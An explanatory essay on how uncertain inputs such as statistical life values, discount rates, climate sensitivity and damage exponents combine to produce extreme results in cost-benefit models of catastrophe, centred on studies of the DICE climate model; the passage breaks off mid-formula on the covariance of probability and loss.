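# Uncertain inputs and extreme results in cost-benefit models of catastrophic risk

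## What does a cost-benefit model of a catastrophe calculate, and which inputs are uncertain?

A cost-benefit model of a catastrophe compares the cost of a protective measure with the harm it prevents on average. Economists have built such models for climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments use the same method for everyday rules on car safety or clean air, where past records show roughly how often the harm occurs, but there is no such record for global catastrophes. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, describe catastrophic risks as hazards that kill many people or destroy property on a huge scale. The timing and consequences of such events are hard to predict because the events are rare and their sizes tend to follow fat-tailed distributions, in which probability falls only slowly as size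 increases.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) traces cost-benefit models of catastrophe to Richard Posner, the American judge who wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and to Jason Matheny, who argued in 2007 that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century would be worth far more than it cost. Many later models also support spending much more than governments now do. Nobody knows the inputs to these models well, so it matters a good deal which inputs produce the result.

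### The basic calculation

Four numbers make up the simplest version: the probability of the event (p), the loss if it happens (L), the share of the risk that a measure removes (r), and the cost of the measure (C). The measure passes if

p × r × L > C.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss, which is the average loss across all outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $100 billion. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk has an expected benefit of $10 billion, so it is worth buying if it costs $4 billion. If the probability is 0.2% instead, the expected benefit drops to $2 billion and the measure costs more than it is worth. The benefit equals the cost at a probability of 0.4%, which is called the break-even probability.

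Many models calculate how large a measure should be instead of whether to adopt it. They raise a tax or a budget until the last dollar of cost brings just one dollar of expected benefit. DICE, William Nordhaus's model of economic growth and climate change, calculates its best carbon tax this way.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the costs and benefits to the United States of a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such an event. For a population of 330 million, the package therefore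 saves 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, they discount it to $646 billion, which is about 1.6 times the cost.

The least certain input here is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and asking whether the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one. They consider that a low bar. It may be, but the figure is a judgment, and the whole benefit is proportional to it.

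### Deaths in money

The $7 million is a value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together save one expected life. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to save one life on average. US agencies infer the sum mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay.

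Official estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now yields $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, even before accounting for the probability of a catastrophe.

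A price for tiny risks may not carry over to the death of everyone. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million by the world's population, which gives a loss of about $35 quadrillion for 7 billion people. The study rejects Posner's practice of valuing lives differently according to how probable the harm is, because a life is worth the same whatever the risk to it. That is a reasonable moral view, but the statistical value of a life measures what people would pay, and they cannot pay more than they have. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, while average income is about $85,000 a year. Jones treats the $100,000 as a claim on many years of remaining life and spreads the payment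 over a decade or two.

Martin and Pindyck (2019) observe in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that most of the economic literature treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption (the goods and services people use), which leaves out deaths. They convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and find that society should be willing to give up 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

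An agency may leave benefits out of a cost-benefit analysis because they are uncertain. A critical commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considers the health benefits too uncertain to quantify. The agency still counts industry's compliance costs. Omitting a benefit has the same effect as valuing it at exactly zero, the extreme low end of the range.

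### Distant losses and large losses

Discounting reduces the value of costs and benefits that come later. At a yearly rate d, a benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as B/(1 + d)^t. A benefit of $100 ten years away counts as $74 at 3% and $51 at 7%. If it is a century away, it counts as about $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. Future years of life are discounted in the same way. An American aged 40 can expect another 40.7 years, which Kearsley discounts to 23.1 years at 3% and 13.7 at 7%.

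The discount rate depends partly on how much weight the present should give to the future, so measurement alone can't settle it. US agencies have long run their analyses at both 3% and 7%. A November 2023 revision of the federal guidance lowered the rate to 2% (Columbia Law School, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*), but the Trump administration revoked the revision (Viscusi 2025). At 2%, Shulman and Thornley's figure of $646 billion would have been about $1.04 trillion. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* starts from a rate of zero, arguing that all generations count equally, and finds that the benefits shrink as the rate rises.

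The size of a loss matters as well as its date. Economists use a utility function to translate consumption into well-being, and they give it a curve, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. This curvature is called risk aversion. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ),

where c is consumption, θ is the degree of risk aversion and ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets θ at 2, and the formula becomes ū − 1/c. Take normal consumption as 1. Losing a quarter of it lowers well-being by 1/0.75 − 1, or one third. Losing half lowers it by 1/0.5 − 1, or 1, which is three times as much for twice the loss. Losing nine tenths lowers it by 9. People with this utility function would rather give up a quarter of their consumption for certain than face an even chance of losing half or nothing, although the average loss is the same.

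Curvature also complicates the test of whether benefits exceed costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each measure passes the test on its own. This is partly because paying for one large measure leaves less consumption to pay for the next, so each further sacrifice reduces welfare more.

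### What the modeller does not know

The probability of the catastrophe is usually the most uncertain input. No event has yet killed 5 billion people, so Shulman and Thornley rely on near misses, statistical extrapolation and published judgments. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and combine them into a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. Each of these estimates is open to argument. For a war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, they cite an estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range.

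Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a number in a given set of equations, while model error is the chance that the equations or the reasoning are wrong. *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a white paper for the US health department (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021), likewise lists data, models and assumptions as separate sources of uncertainty. The distinction matters for Jones's model, which assumes that the first dollars spent on AI safety remove the most risk and later dollars remove steadily less. Safety spending might instead achieve nothing until it reaches some minimum scale. No choice of parameters in Jones's model could produce that pattern, so an analyst could test every value in the allowed ranges without finding the problem.

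In a Monte Carlo analysis, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The results can be sorted into percentiles, with 95% of the runs giving a result at or below the 95th percentile. Jones ran the AI model 10 million times, drawing the risk of extinction evenly from between 0% and 2% and varying four other inputs. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's yearly output) on reducing the risk, but the average doesn't show that spending nothing was best in 33.1% of the runs.

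Percentiles of this kind reflect uncertainty about the parameters but not model error, because every run uses the same equations. They also depend on the distributions the analyst chooses. When Jones let the risk of extinction range up to 10%, the average recommendation rose to 20.7% of GDP. Another source of error is ignoring dependence between the inputs, a tendency to be high or low together. Baxter and colleagues give the example of a simulation that draws people's height and weight separately and so produces six-foot adults who weigh 100 pounds. In a catastrophe model, it is more worrying if the simulation produces too few joint extremes, cases in which two or more inputs lie far out in their own distributions at the same time. Separate draws will cause this if a high probability and a high loss tend to occur together.

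### Adding and multiplying

The effect of two inputs being extreme at once depends on how the model combines them. Suppose two inputs each normally equal 1 but could each equal 10. If the model adds them, the normal result is 2, one high input gives 11, and two give 20. Each high input adds 9, regardless of the other's value. If the model multiplies them, the normal result is 1, one high input gives 10, and two give 100. Raising either input alone adds 9, so the two separate effects account for only 18 of the total increase of 99. The other 81 is interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both inputs change together.

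Catastrophe models mostly multiply their inputs together. Shulman and Thornley describe their first calculation as conservative, then replace three of its inputs with values they find more reasonable. The table shows how each replacement alone changes the benefit-cost ratio, calculated by simple arithmetic from their figures, and how all three change it together.

| Input changed | Benefit divided by cost |
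|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Package cuts the risk by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Value of a statistical life is $11.8 million instead of $7 million | 2.7 |
| Discount rate is 3% instead of 7% | 2.4 |
| All three | 20 |

If the three separate gains were added, the ratio would reach about 10. It reaches about twice that because the changes multiply, so several moderate changes can greatly increase the result. None of the new values is extreme by the standards of the field: $11.8 million was the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, 3% is one of the two customary discount rates, and 0.5 points is Shulman and Thornley's own best estimate.

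### A forecast is not a recommendation

A cost-benefit model can produce a large ratio even when disaster is unlikely, because its forecast is separate from its recommendation. A forecast describes what will happen, or how likely it is, if nobody acts. A recommendation is the policy that gives the best result in the model, and it also depends on what the policy costs and how well it works. At Jones's central values, the forecast is a 99% chance that no extinction occurs, and the recommendation is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. In one version of the model in Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction seems almost negligible, yet a planner acting for society would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, particularly if the planner is patient and AI is expected to bring fast growth.

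Including a catastrophe in a cost-benefit model does not always reverse the model's recommendation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether scientific research is still worthwhile if it also makes man-made biological catastrophes possible. It uses two estimates of the added yearly risk of death from a forecasting tournament, 0.0021% from superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 0.0385% from specialists. With the specialists' estimate, the returns to science fall by about 28% but remain large enough to support funding it. They reach zero only at an added risk of 0.16% a year, equivalent to a disaster that kills half of humanity every 320 years.

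The physicist Adrian Kent makes a related distinction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He accepts that judging a risk sensibly requires weighing what people gain by taking it. But benefits that outweigh a risk can show only that it is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

A model can therefore recommend drastic action without forecasting a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether this takes one extreme input or several. When inputs are multiplied together, one that is a hundred times its usual value has the same effect as two that are each ten times theirs. If no single input could plausibly be that high, several must be high at once to produce the result. A single very low input can also cancel out the high ones, so a measure that removes almost none of the risk is poor value even if the event would be terrible.

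## Does the DICE climate model produce a catastrophe only when several inputs are extreme?

Economists have studied this question largely with DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, varied two of its inputs and found that it forecasts an economic disaster when both are high, but generally not when only one is. This result holds up well for the forecast, but the recommended policy becomes stricter when either input rises alone. Other economists have since produced a collapse in DICE by changing its equations, in one case while leaving the warming response at its usual value.

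### How DICE turns emissions into losses

DICE treats the world as one economy with a single product, which people either consume or invest. Investment adds to the capital that produces later output. Production releases carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and warming destroys part of each year's output. Cutting emissions also reduces output, and the loss rises steeply as the cut approaches 100%. For any set of inputs, a computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest well-being over several centuries, with later well-being counting for less.

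The forecast comes from a run without new climate policy, which modellers call business as usual, and the recommendation comes from a run in which the model calculates which emission cuts to make. Nordhaus used the 2007 version to arrive at a carbon tax of $7.40 per ton of carbon dioxide, rising to $25 in 2050 and $55 in 2100. Emissions would grow by 166% over the century under business as usual and by 52% under the tax.

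One of the two inputs that Ackerman and colleagues varied is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. DICE-2007 sets it at 3 °C. The other is the damage exponent, N, which controls how fast losses grow as the planet warms. It appears in the model's loss function:

d = aT^N / (1 + aT^N), with a = 0.002838.

T is the warming since 1900 in °C, and d is the share of output that the warming destroys. The denominator keeps the loss below 100%. Nordhaus used an exponent of 2 and chose the coefficient a to match an estimated loss of 1.77% of output at 2.5 °C.

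About two thirds of that 1.77% is an allowance for catastrophe. Nordhaus added the expected loss from an abrupt catastrophe, 1.2% of output at 2.5 °C of warming, to the ordinary losses. DICE therefore subtracts a small, certain loss in place of a large, unlikely one. No run includes the abrupt loss, so the results can show a disaster only if the ordinary inputs are high enough to produce it.

The exponent N makes little difference at low temperatures but a very large one at high temperatures. Half of output disappears when aT^N reaches 1. When N is 2, that takes 18.8 °C of warming, far more than in even the most catastrophic climate scenarios. It takes 7.1 °C when N is 3, 4.3 °C when N is 4, and 3.2 °C when N is 5.

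### Warming and the exponent together

The table shows how warming and the exponent in the loss function interact. It gives the calculated share of output lost at two values of each.

| Warming | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 6 °C | 9.3% | 78.6% |

Doubling the warming alone adds 6.8 percentage points to the loss, and doubling the exponent alone adds 16.2 points. Doubling both adds 76.1 points, about 53 more than the two separate increases combined.

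This goes further than ordinary multiplication, because the exponent determines how much the loss grows as warming increases. Doubling the warming makes aT^N 4 times as large when N is 2 and 16 times as large when N is 4. A higher exponent increases the loss only above 1 °C. At 1 °C it has no effect, since 1 raised to any power is 1, and below 1 °C it makes the loss smaller.

The calculation uses warming, but the uncertain input is climate sensitivity. A sensitivity of 6 °C means that the planet would eventually warm by 6 °C if carbon dioxide settled at twice its pre-industrial level. In DICE, the warming in a given year also depends on how much people emit and how quickly the oceans absorb heat, so finding out whether the interaction remains requires running the whole model.

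### Half a million draws

Nordhaus had already done a Monte Carlo analysis of DICE. He drew eight inputs from normal distributions, which give extreme values very little probability, and ran the model only 100 times, so the analysis could reveal little about extreme cases. The runs with the most climate change had the highest incomes, because he assumed more uncertainty about economic growth than about the climate, and fast growth raised both income and emissions.

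Ackerman and colleagues varied only climate sensitivity and the exponent, but allowed both to take much more extreme values. For sensitivity, they started from the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. That assessment implied a 10% chance of a value below 1.5 °C, a middle estimate of 3 °C and a 17% chance of a value above 4.5 °C. The economist Martin Weitzman had also estimated a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve, fitted all these points well. Its average is 3.35 °C.

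They drew the exponent from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a peak at 2 and a maximum of 5. They chose this range to be comparable with other analysts' guesses. PAGE, the model behind the British government's 2006 Stern Review, drew its exponent from a range of 1 to 3.

They also removed two limits from the program, a ceiling on temperature and a minimum capital stock. The minimum capital stock in effect kept consumption from falling too low. Neither limit affects DICE at its default settings, but both would have blocked the outcomes that the experiment was designed to find.

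Running DICE half a million times would have taken too much computing, so the team rounded sensitivity to the nearest whole degree, from 1 to 35, and the exponent to the nearest quarter, from 1 to 5. This left 35 × 17 = 595 combinations. They ran DICE once for each combination and used the result for every random draw that rounded to it. In the smaller samples, where they could also run every draw without rounding, the two methods gave very similar answers.

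The samples ranged from 1,000 to 500,000 draws. The team used such large samples because of Weitzman's "dismal theorem", according to which a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. If that were true of DICE, the average loss should have kept rising as larger samples included rarer and worse cases, but it hardly changed. The team recorded the lowest consumption per person at any time in each 600-year run. This minimum averaged $6,590 with 1,000 draws and $6,610 in every larger sample, compared with $6,620 under the default settings.

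Those averages included disastrous results from one part of the grid. Consumption per person never fell below its starting level when both inputs were low or moderate, but it fell steeply when both were high, in the worst cases to levels that Ackerman and colleagues call potentially unsustainable. The good outcomes dominated the average because they were far more probable and DICE's losses didn't grow quickly enough for the rare bad cases to outweigh them.

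Whether consumption falls below its starting level depends more on the damage exponent than on climate sensitivity. With an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below that level as long as sensitivity stayed below 10 °C, the 99th percentile. With an exponent of 4, it began to do so at a sensitivity about midway between 3 and 10 °C, and with an exponent of 5, it did so across that whole range. An exponent at the very top of its distribution can therefore cause such a fall without an extreme sensitivity.

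Economic growth explains part of the safe region. Dietz and Stern (2014), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, report that consumption per person in a later standard version of DICE is more than 15 times as high in 2205 as in 2005. If people become 15 times as rich, warming has to destroy more than 93% of output to leave them poorer than they were at the start. A loss of 78.6% would still leave them about three times as rich as at the start, so the lowest consumption in a run doesn't reflect that loss. Ackerman and colleagues also measured total discounted well-being, which does include such losses, and found much the same pattern. Well-being barely changed with climate sensitivity when the damage exponent was 2 or 3, but responded strongly when it was 4 or 5. Discounting probably contributes to this pattern, since the heaviest losses come late.

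### The recommendation has no safe region

Ackerman and colleagues measured the model's recommendation by how long the best policy takes to end carbon emissions. This time varies with the inputs across their whole range.

| Damage exponent | Sensitivity 3 °C | Sensitivity 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 years | more than 100 years |
| 4 or 5 | 100 years or less | 30 years or less |

Under the best policy, emissions end many decades earlier if either climate sensitivity or the damage exponent is raised alone. Sensitivity has about the same effect at every exponent, so the two inputs interact little when the result is measured in years. Most of the shift occurs as sensitivity rises from 3 to 6 °C, well before the far tail of its distribution. At the highest values of both inputs, emissions end in the first decade.

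The forecast and the recommendation differ because whether people end up poorer than today depends on the total loss, while how far to cut emissions depends on the slope of the loss function, which is the extra loss from a little more warming. At 3 °C with an exponent of 2, the slope is about 1.6% of output per degree. It rises to 2.8% at 6 °C with the same exponent, and to 20% at 3 °C with an exponent of 4. Either change alone makes emission cuts more valuable, long before total losses are large enough to reverse economic growth. With both changes the slope is 11%, less than with the higher exponent alone, because so much output has already been lost.

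With a damage exponent of 2 or 3, Ackerman and colleagues describe the policy's response to higher climate sensitivity as only a modest acceleration. That is fair if the concern is the next 30 years, since a deadline more than a century away still permits slow action now. But one uncertain input can shorten the schedule by decades, which is a considerable change, even though no single input can make the model forecast a catastrophe.

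The average date was about 180 years in all the samples, but in each run the computer chose the best policy for known values of sensitivity and the exponent. The exercise therefore assumes that people will learn the true values fairly soon and act accordingly. A government that must choose one policy before it knows these values faces a different problem, which averaging the 595 policies does not solve, however they are weighted.

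### Nordhaus's three conditions

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus replied to Weitzman that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, Reason magazine's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, describes a set of DICE runs at the end of Nordhaus's critique. According to Bailey, Nordhaus defined a catastrophe as a fall in world consumption per person to at least 50% below its current level. Because the model projects so much growth, consumption would then be at least 90% below the projected level.

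In Bailey's account, DICE produced a catastrophe only when climate sensitivity was 10 °C, losses mounted rapidly beyond a tipping point at 3 °C of warming, and nobody could act to stop it. Even with all the physical and economic inputs at extreme values, there were still 80 years to cut emissions to zero and avoid the disaster.

The tipping point has the same effect on the loss function as a very high exponent, N. As N rises, the function gets closer to a vertical line, with small losses below some temperature and ruin above it. Nordhaus's first two conditions are therefore close to the combination of extreme inputs that Ackerman and colleagues found to produce a catastrophe.

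However, the absence of any policy is a choice rather than an uncertain input, and the purpose of a cost-benefit analysis is to inform that choice. Someone predicting the future may reasonably multiply by the probability that governments do nothing, but someone advising a government on whether to act can't. The calculation would then treat the risk of inaction as small because governments will probably act. For the adviser, that leaves two conditions, since the third, the absence of policy, is the option under review.

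The 80 years are the deadline for avoiding a catastrophe, whereas the dates in the table above are the ones that Ackerman and colleagues calculated would give the highest well-being. The best date comes earlier because losses short of catastrophe also count. And the deadline is useful only to people who discover the high sensitivity and the tipping point in time.

### What happens when the growth equations change

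Both experiments kept DICE's growth equations, in which productivity (the output from given amounts of labor and capital) rises along a fixed path. Warming reduces a year's output but not productivity, so it affects later years only by leaving less to invest. Dietz and Stern thought this was unrealistic and tried two alternatives.

In their first model, part of the loss falls on capital. Storms wreck infrastructure, for example, or people abandon buildings on the coast. Capital follows the equation

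K(next) = (1 − D_K)(1 − δ)K + I,

where K is capital, I is new investment, δ is normal wear and D_K is the share of capital that climate change destroys. Firms also learn from investing in this model, so a loss of capital is a loss of knowledge too. In the second model, the loss falls on productivity itself, which recovers slowly. The immediate losses are the same size as before in both models, but they now reduce what the economy can produce later.

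Dietz and Stern also changed the loss function by adding a term in T^6.754, following Weitzman. The term has little effect on losses until temperatures are high. In one version, half of output is lost at 6 °C of warming, and in the other at 4 °C, where the standard function gives a loss of about 4%. The 2007 function would need an exponent of about 3.3 to give a 50% loss at 6 °C, or about 4.2 to give it at 4 °C. Both exponents are within the range that Ackerman and colleagues used.

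The table shows consumption per person in 2205 under business as usual, as a multiple of the 2005 level. It also shows the best carbon price for 2015, in 2005 dollars per ton of carbon. The price per ton of carbon dioxide is a little over a quarter as high. Where there are two figures, the first is for losses that fall partly on capital and the second is for losses that fall partly on productivity.

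| Version of DICE | Consumption in 2205 | Carbon price in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | more than 15 | $44 |
| New growth equation only | 13.3 and 11.4 | $76 and $118 |
| Also, half of output lost at 6 °C | 8.3 and 5.8 | $91 and $133 |
| Also, half of output lost at 6 °C, with sensitivity 6 °C | about 1 or less | $196 and $271 |
| Also, half of output lost at 4 °C | about 1 or less | $178 and $233 |

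The last row matters most for the claim that a catastrophe requires several extreme inputs. Living standards peak before the end of this century and then collapse, even though climate sensitivity is 3 °C, its ordinary value. Under business as usual, warming in these runs reaches about 3.5 °C by 2100, so it approaches the level that causes heavy losses without an unusually high climate sensitivity. The fourth row shows a similar collapse with a less steep loss function and a high sensitivity, the combination that Ackerman and colleagues would have predicted.

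The last row doesn't establish that one extreme input is enough for a catastrophe, because Dietz and Stern report the steep loss functions only together with the new growth equations. Their runs don't show what a steep function would do to standard DICE. They observe, however, that the two growth models give similar forecasts once immediate losses are severe, which suggests that the details of growth matter less at that point. Leaving out the effect of losses on growth is a model error, and correcting it can reduce the number of extreme inputs needed for a disaster.

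Much less extreme inputs are again enough to raise the carbon price. With the standard loss function and an ordinary climate sensitivity, the new growth equations nearly double or almost triple it, depending on which is used, even though people in 2205 are still more than 11 times as rich as in 2005. The best policy ends industrial emissions by 2105 in the productivity version, compared with a cut of only 45% by then in the standard version.

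Dietz and Stern then made climate sensitivity uncertain. Unlike Ackerman and colleagues, they chose a single policy for all 500 draws. The uncertainty lowered or raised the recommended carbon price, depending on the loss function. With the standard function and losses to capital, the 2015 price fell from $76 to $70. With half of output lost at 6 °C it rose from $91 to $101, and with half lost at 4 °C it rose from $178 to $229. Most of the draws were below the average of 2.9 °C, which lowered the price when losses rose gently with warming. When losses rose steeply, the few very high draws outweighed the many low ones.

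They caution against reading too much into the highest prices. DICE has no cost for changing the economy quickly, so very rapid cuts look easier in the model than they would be. But the model also leaves out large-scale loss of life, which would support higher prices.

### Can DICE collapse at all?

Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) go much further in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, arguing that DICE can't generate an economic collapse however large the losses are, and that nobody should use it to assess climate risk. If they are right, searching for extreme combinations of inputs is pointless because the model's equations rule out a collapse.

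Part of their case concerns the growth theory behind DICE. At each moment, only one level of consumption leads to a stable long-run path. The theory assumes that consumers jump to that level after any shock, however far away it is, and rules out every other path. Population and productivity also follow preset schedules regardless of what happens to the climate. With these assumptions, the modeled economy tends strongly to recover.

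They tested the claim on the 2017 version, whose loss function is aT², with a set to 0.00236. They raised a and left the exponent at 2. With a at 0.16236, about 69 times the default, the economy stagnated for a time, then grew again and caught up with Nordhaus's scenario by 2500. At 0.18236, losses reached 98.46% of output at 2.32 °C of warming, but the program still found a best policy, under which the economy eventually recovered. At 0.19236, the program failed to find a valid solution.

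These runs support a narrower conclusion than the one Keen and colleagues draw. In every run, the program could cut emissions at any speed. Warming peaked at 4.08 °C with the default coefficient and at about 2.3 °C with the higher ones, because the best policy cut emissions more when the coefficient was higher. Ackerman and colleagues found their collapse under business as usual, and Nordhaus's conditions also required that nobody act. An economy that survives under the best available policy may still collapse without it. Ackerman and colleagues had also removed the lower limit on capital, while Keen and colleagues report changing only the coefficient.

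Their criticism of the recovery is harder to dismiss. A society that lost 98% of its output would suffer famine and probably war, and there is no reason to expect its productivity to keep improving on schedule. Dietz and Stern's equations partly address this by letting losses damage productivity, which makes collapse much easier to produce. Keen and colleagues also cite work that put scientists' estimates of climate tipping points into DICE, which raised the estimated cost of a ton of emissions more than eightfold. DICE can therefore produce very different results under other assumptions, and its usually optimistic results come partly from its equations and partly from its inputs.

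### How quickly the planet warms

Climate sensitivity measures how much the temperature eventually rises, but losses depend on the temperature at each date. That also depends on the effective heat capacity, which is the amount of heat needed to warm the surface by a given amount. Calel, Stainforth and Dietz examined this second physical input in *Tall tales and Fat tails*. If the heat capacity is lower, the surface warms sooner, although the final temperature is the same.

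They kept the form of DICE's temperature equation, which can be written as

T(next) = T + ξ[F − (F₂/S)T − k(T − T_ocean)].

F is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, F₂ is its value for a doubling of carbon dioxide, S is climate sensitivity, and the term with k is heat passing into the deep ocean. ξ sets the speed of warming and is inversely proportional to the heat capacity of the surface layers. Its default value implies an effective heat capacity of 1.8 gigajoules per square meter for each degree. Observations of the late 20th century suggest a range from 0.2 to 1.7, so DICE's simulated warming is unusually slow.

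Calel and colleagues used the 2009 version to value a policy that keeps carbon dioxide below 500 parts per million on average. They measured the value as the percentage rise in a constant level of consumption that would give the same well-being. They also compared three distributions of climate sensitivity that are identical up to 4.5 °C and put a 25% probability above it, but spread that 25% differently. With the default heat capacity, the policy had these values:

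| Upper tail of climate sensitivity | Nordhaus's loss function | Steeper loss function |
|---|---|---|
| Thinnest | 0.31% | 0.47% |
| Intermediate | 0.34% | 0.75% |
| Fattest | 0.35% | 76.70% |

Changing only the tail adds 0.04 points and changing only the loss function adds 0.16, but changing both adds more than 76, almost all of it from their interaction. The pattern in Ackerman's abatement dates therefore doesn't hold for all policy results. The date for ending emissions responded smoothly to each input, whereas the value of a fixed policy can stay flat and then jump sharply.

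With the steeper loss function, lower heat capacity greatly widened the gap in the policy's value between the thinnest and fattest tails. Under the fattest tail, the value rose from 76.7% at the default heat capacity to about 439,000% at 1.2 and more than 7.5 million percent at 0.6. Under the thinnest tail, the same reductions raised it only from 0.47% to 0.80% and then 1.26%. The very large figures come from the utility function, in which well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A few runs with almost no consumption make the whole future without the policy look nearly worthless, so any policy that prevents them has an enormous percentage value. These figures are better evidence that the calculation has become unstable than of how much anyone should pay for the policy.

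Under Nordhaus's loss function, no value of climate sensitivity, alone or in any reasonable combination with heat capacity, brings output close to zero within the 400 years of the analysis. Calel and colleagues calculate that, with this function, warming of 10 °C destroys only 17% of world output and warming of 20 °C less than half. This is consistent with the pattern in Ackerman's grid. A steep loss function seems to be the only condition that a collapse in DICE always requires. Given one, high sensitivity, fast warming, or damage to the sources of growth can each produce a collapse.

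### Newer estimates of the two inputs

Evidence on climate sensitivity has changed since Ackerman and colleagues chose their distribution. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and a probability of at most 10% for values above 6 °C. Dietz and Stern fitted a curve to these figures and got a 95th percentile of 5.3 °C, compared with Weitzman's 7 °C. The chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C is about 3% and about 9% under the two fitted curves, respectively.

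Much of that reduction comes from the choice of curve. The IPCC's limit of 10% is loose enough to allow either figure, and the older distribution relied on Weitzman's own estimates for its top two points. Calel and colleagues doubt that the literature can supply one best distribution, since the published ones overlap in their data and methods and differ most in the upper tail. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue for cutting the distribution off at around 12 °C, which would still allow the 10 °C in his own catastrophe runs.

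The loss function has moved the other way. Keen and colleagues list Nordhaus's revisions, in which the coefficient on squared warming fell from 0.0028388 in 2008 to 0.00227 in 2018. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, raised it to 0.003467 in DICE-2023, where the loss is

d = 0.003467 T².

At 3 °C of warming, the loss is 3.12% of output. Published studies of climate losses account for 1.62 points of this, a study of tipping points for 1 point, and a judgment about omitted effects for the remaining 0.5. At 6 °C, the loss is 12.5%. Without any extreme input, the revised loss estimates, together with new discount rates and a revised climate module, led to a much higher estimate of the cost of emissions and a significantly lower temperature under the best policy.

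DICE-2023 keeps the exponent at 2. Putting its new coefficient into the 2007 formula with an exponent of 4 gives a loss of 82% at 6 °C, compared with 79% before, so the revision makes the result of combining extreme inputs only slightly worse. It does not make that combination less likely either. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their function for warming of 1 to 4 °C and warn against relying on it at much higher temperatures, where there is very little evidence. A lower chance of very high sensitivity would make the combination rarer, other things being equal. But the collapse depends mostly on how steeply losses rise beyond 4 °C, and DICE-2023 provides no new information on that.

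## How improbable is a joint extreme, and when is one extreme input enough?

A collapse in DICE requires a steep loss function and usually another extreme input, such as a high climate sensitivity. The weight a forecast of collapse deserves depends on how often the inputs reach such values together, which can't be determined from their separate distributions alone.

Every input has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. If two inputs are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, the chance that both do so is 5% of 5%, or 0.25% (one in 400). For three independent inputs, it is one in 8,000. If two inputs are dependent, the chance can be anywhere from zero, when one is never high while the other is, to 5%, when they always rise and fall together. That upper limit is 20 times the figure for two independent inputs.

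### Why probability and loss may move together

In a cost-benefit model, the pair that matters most is the probability p and the loss L. The average of their product is

E[pL] = E[p] × E[L] + Cov(p, L),

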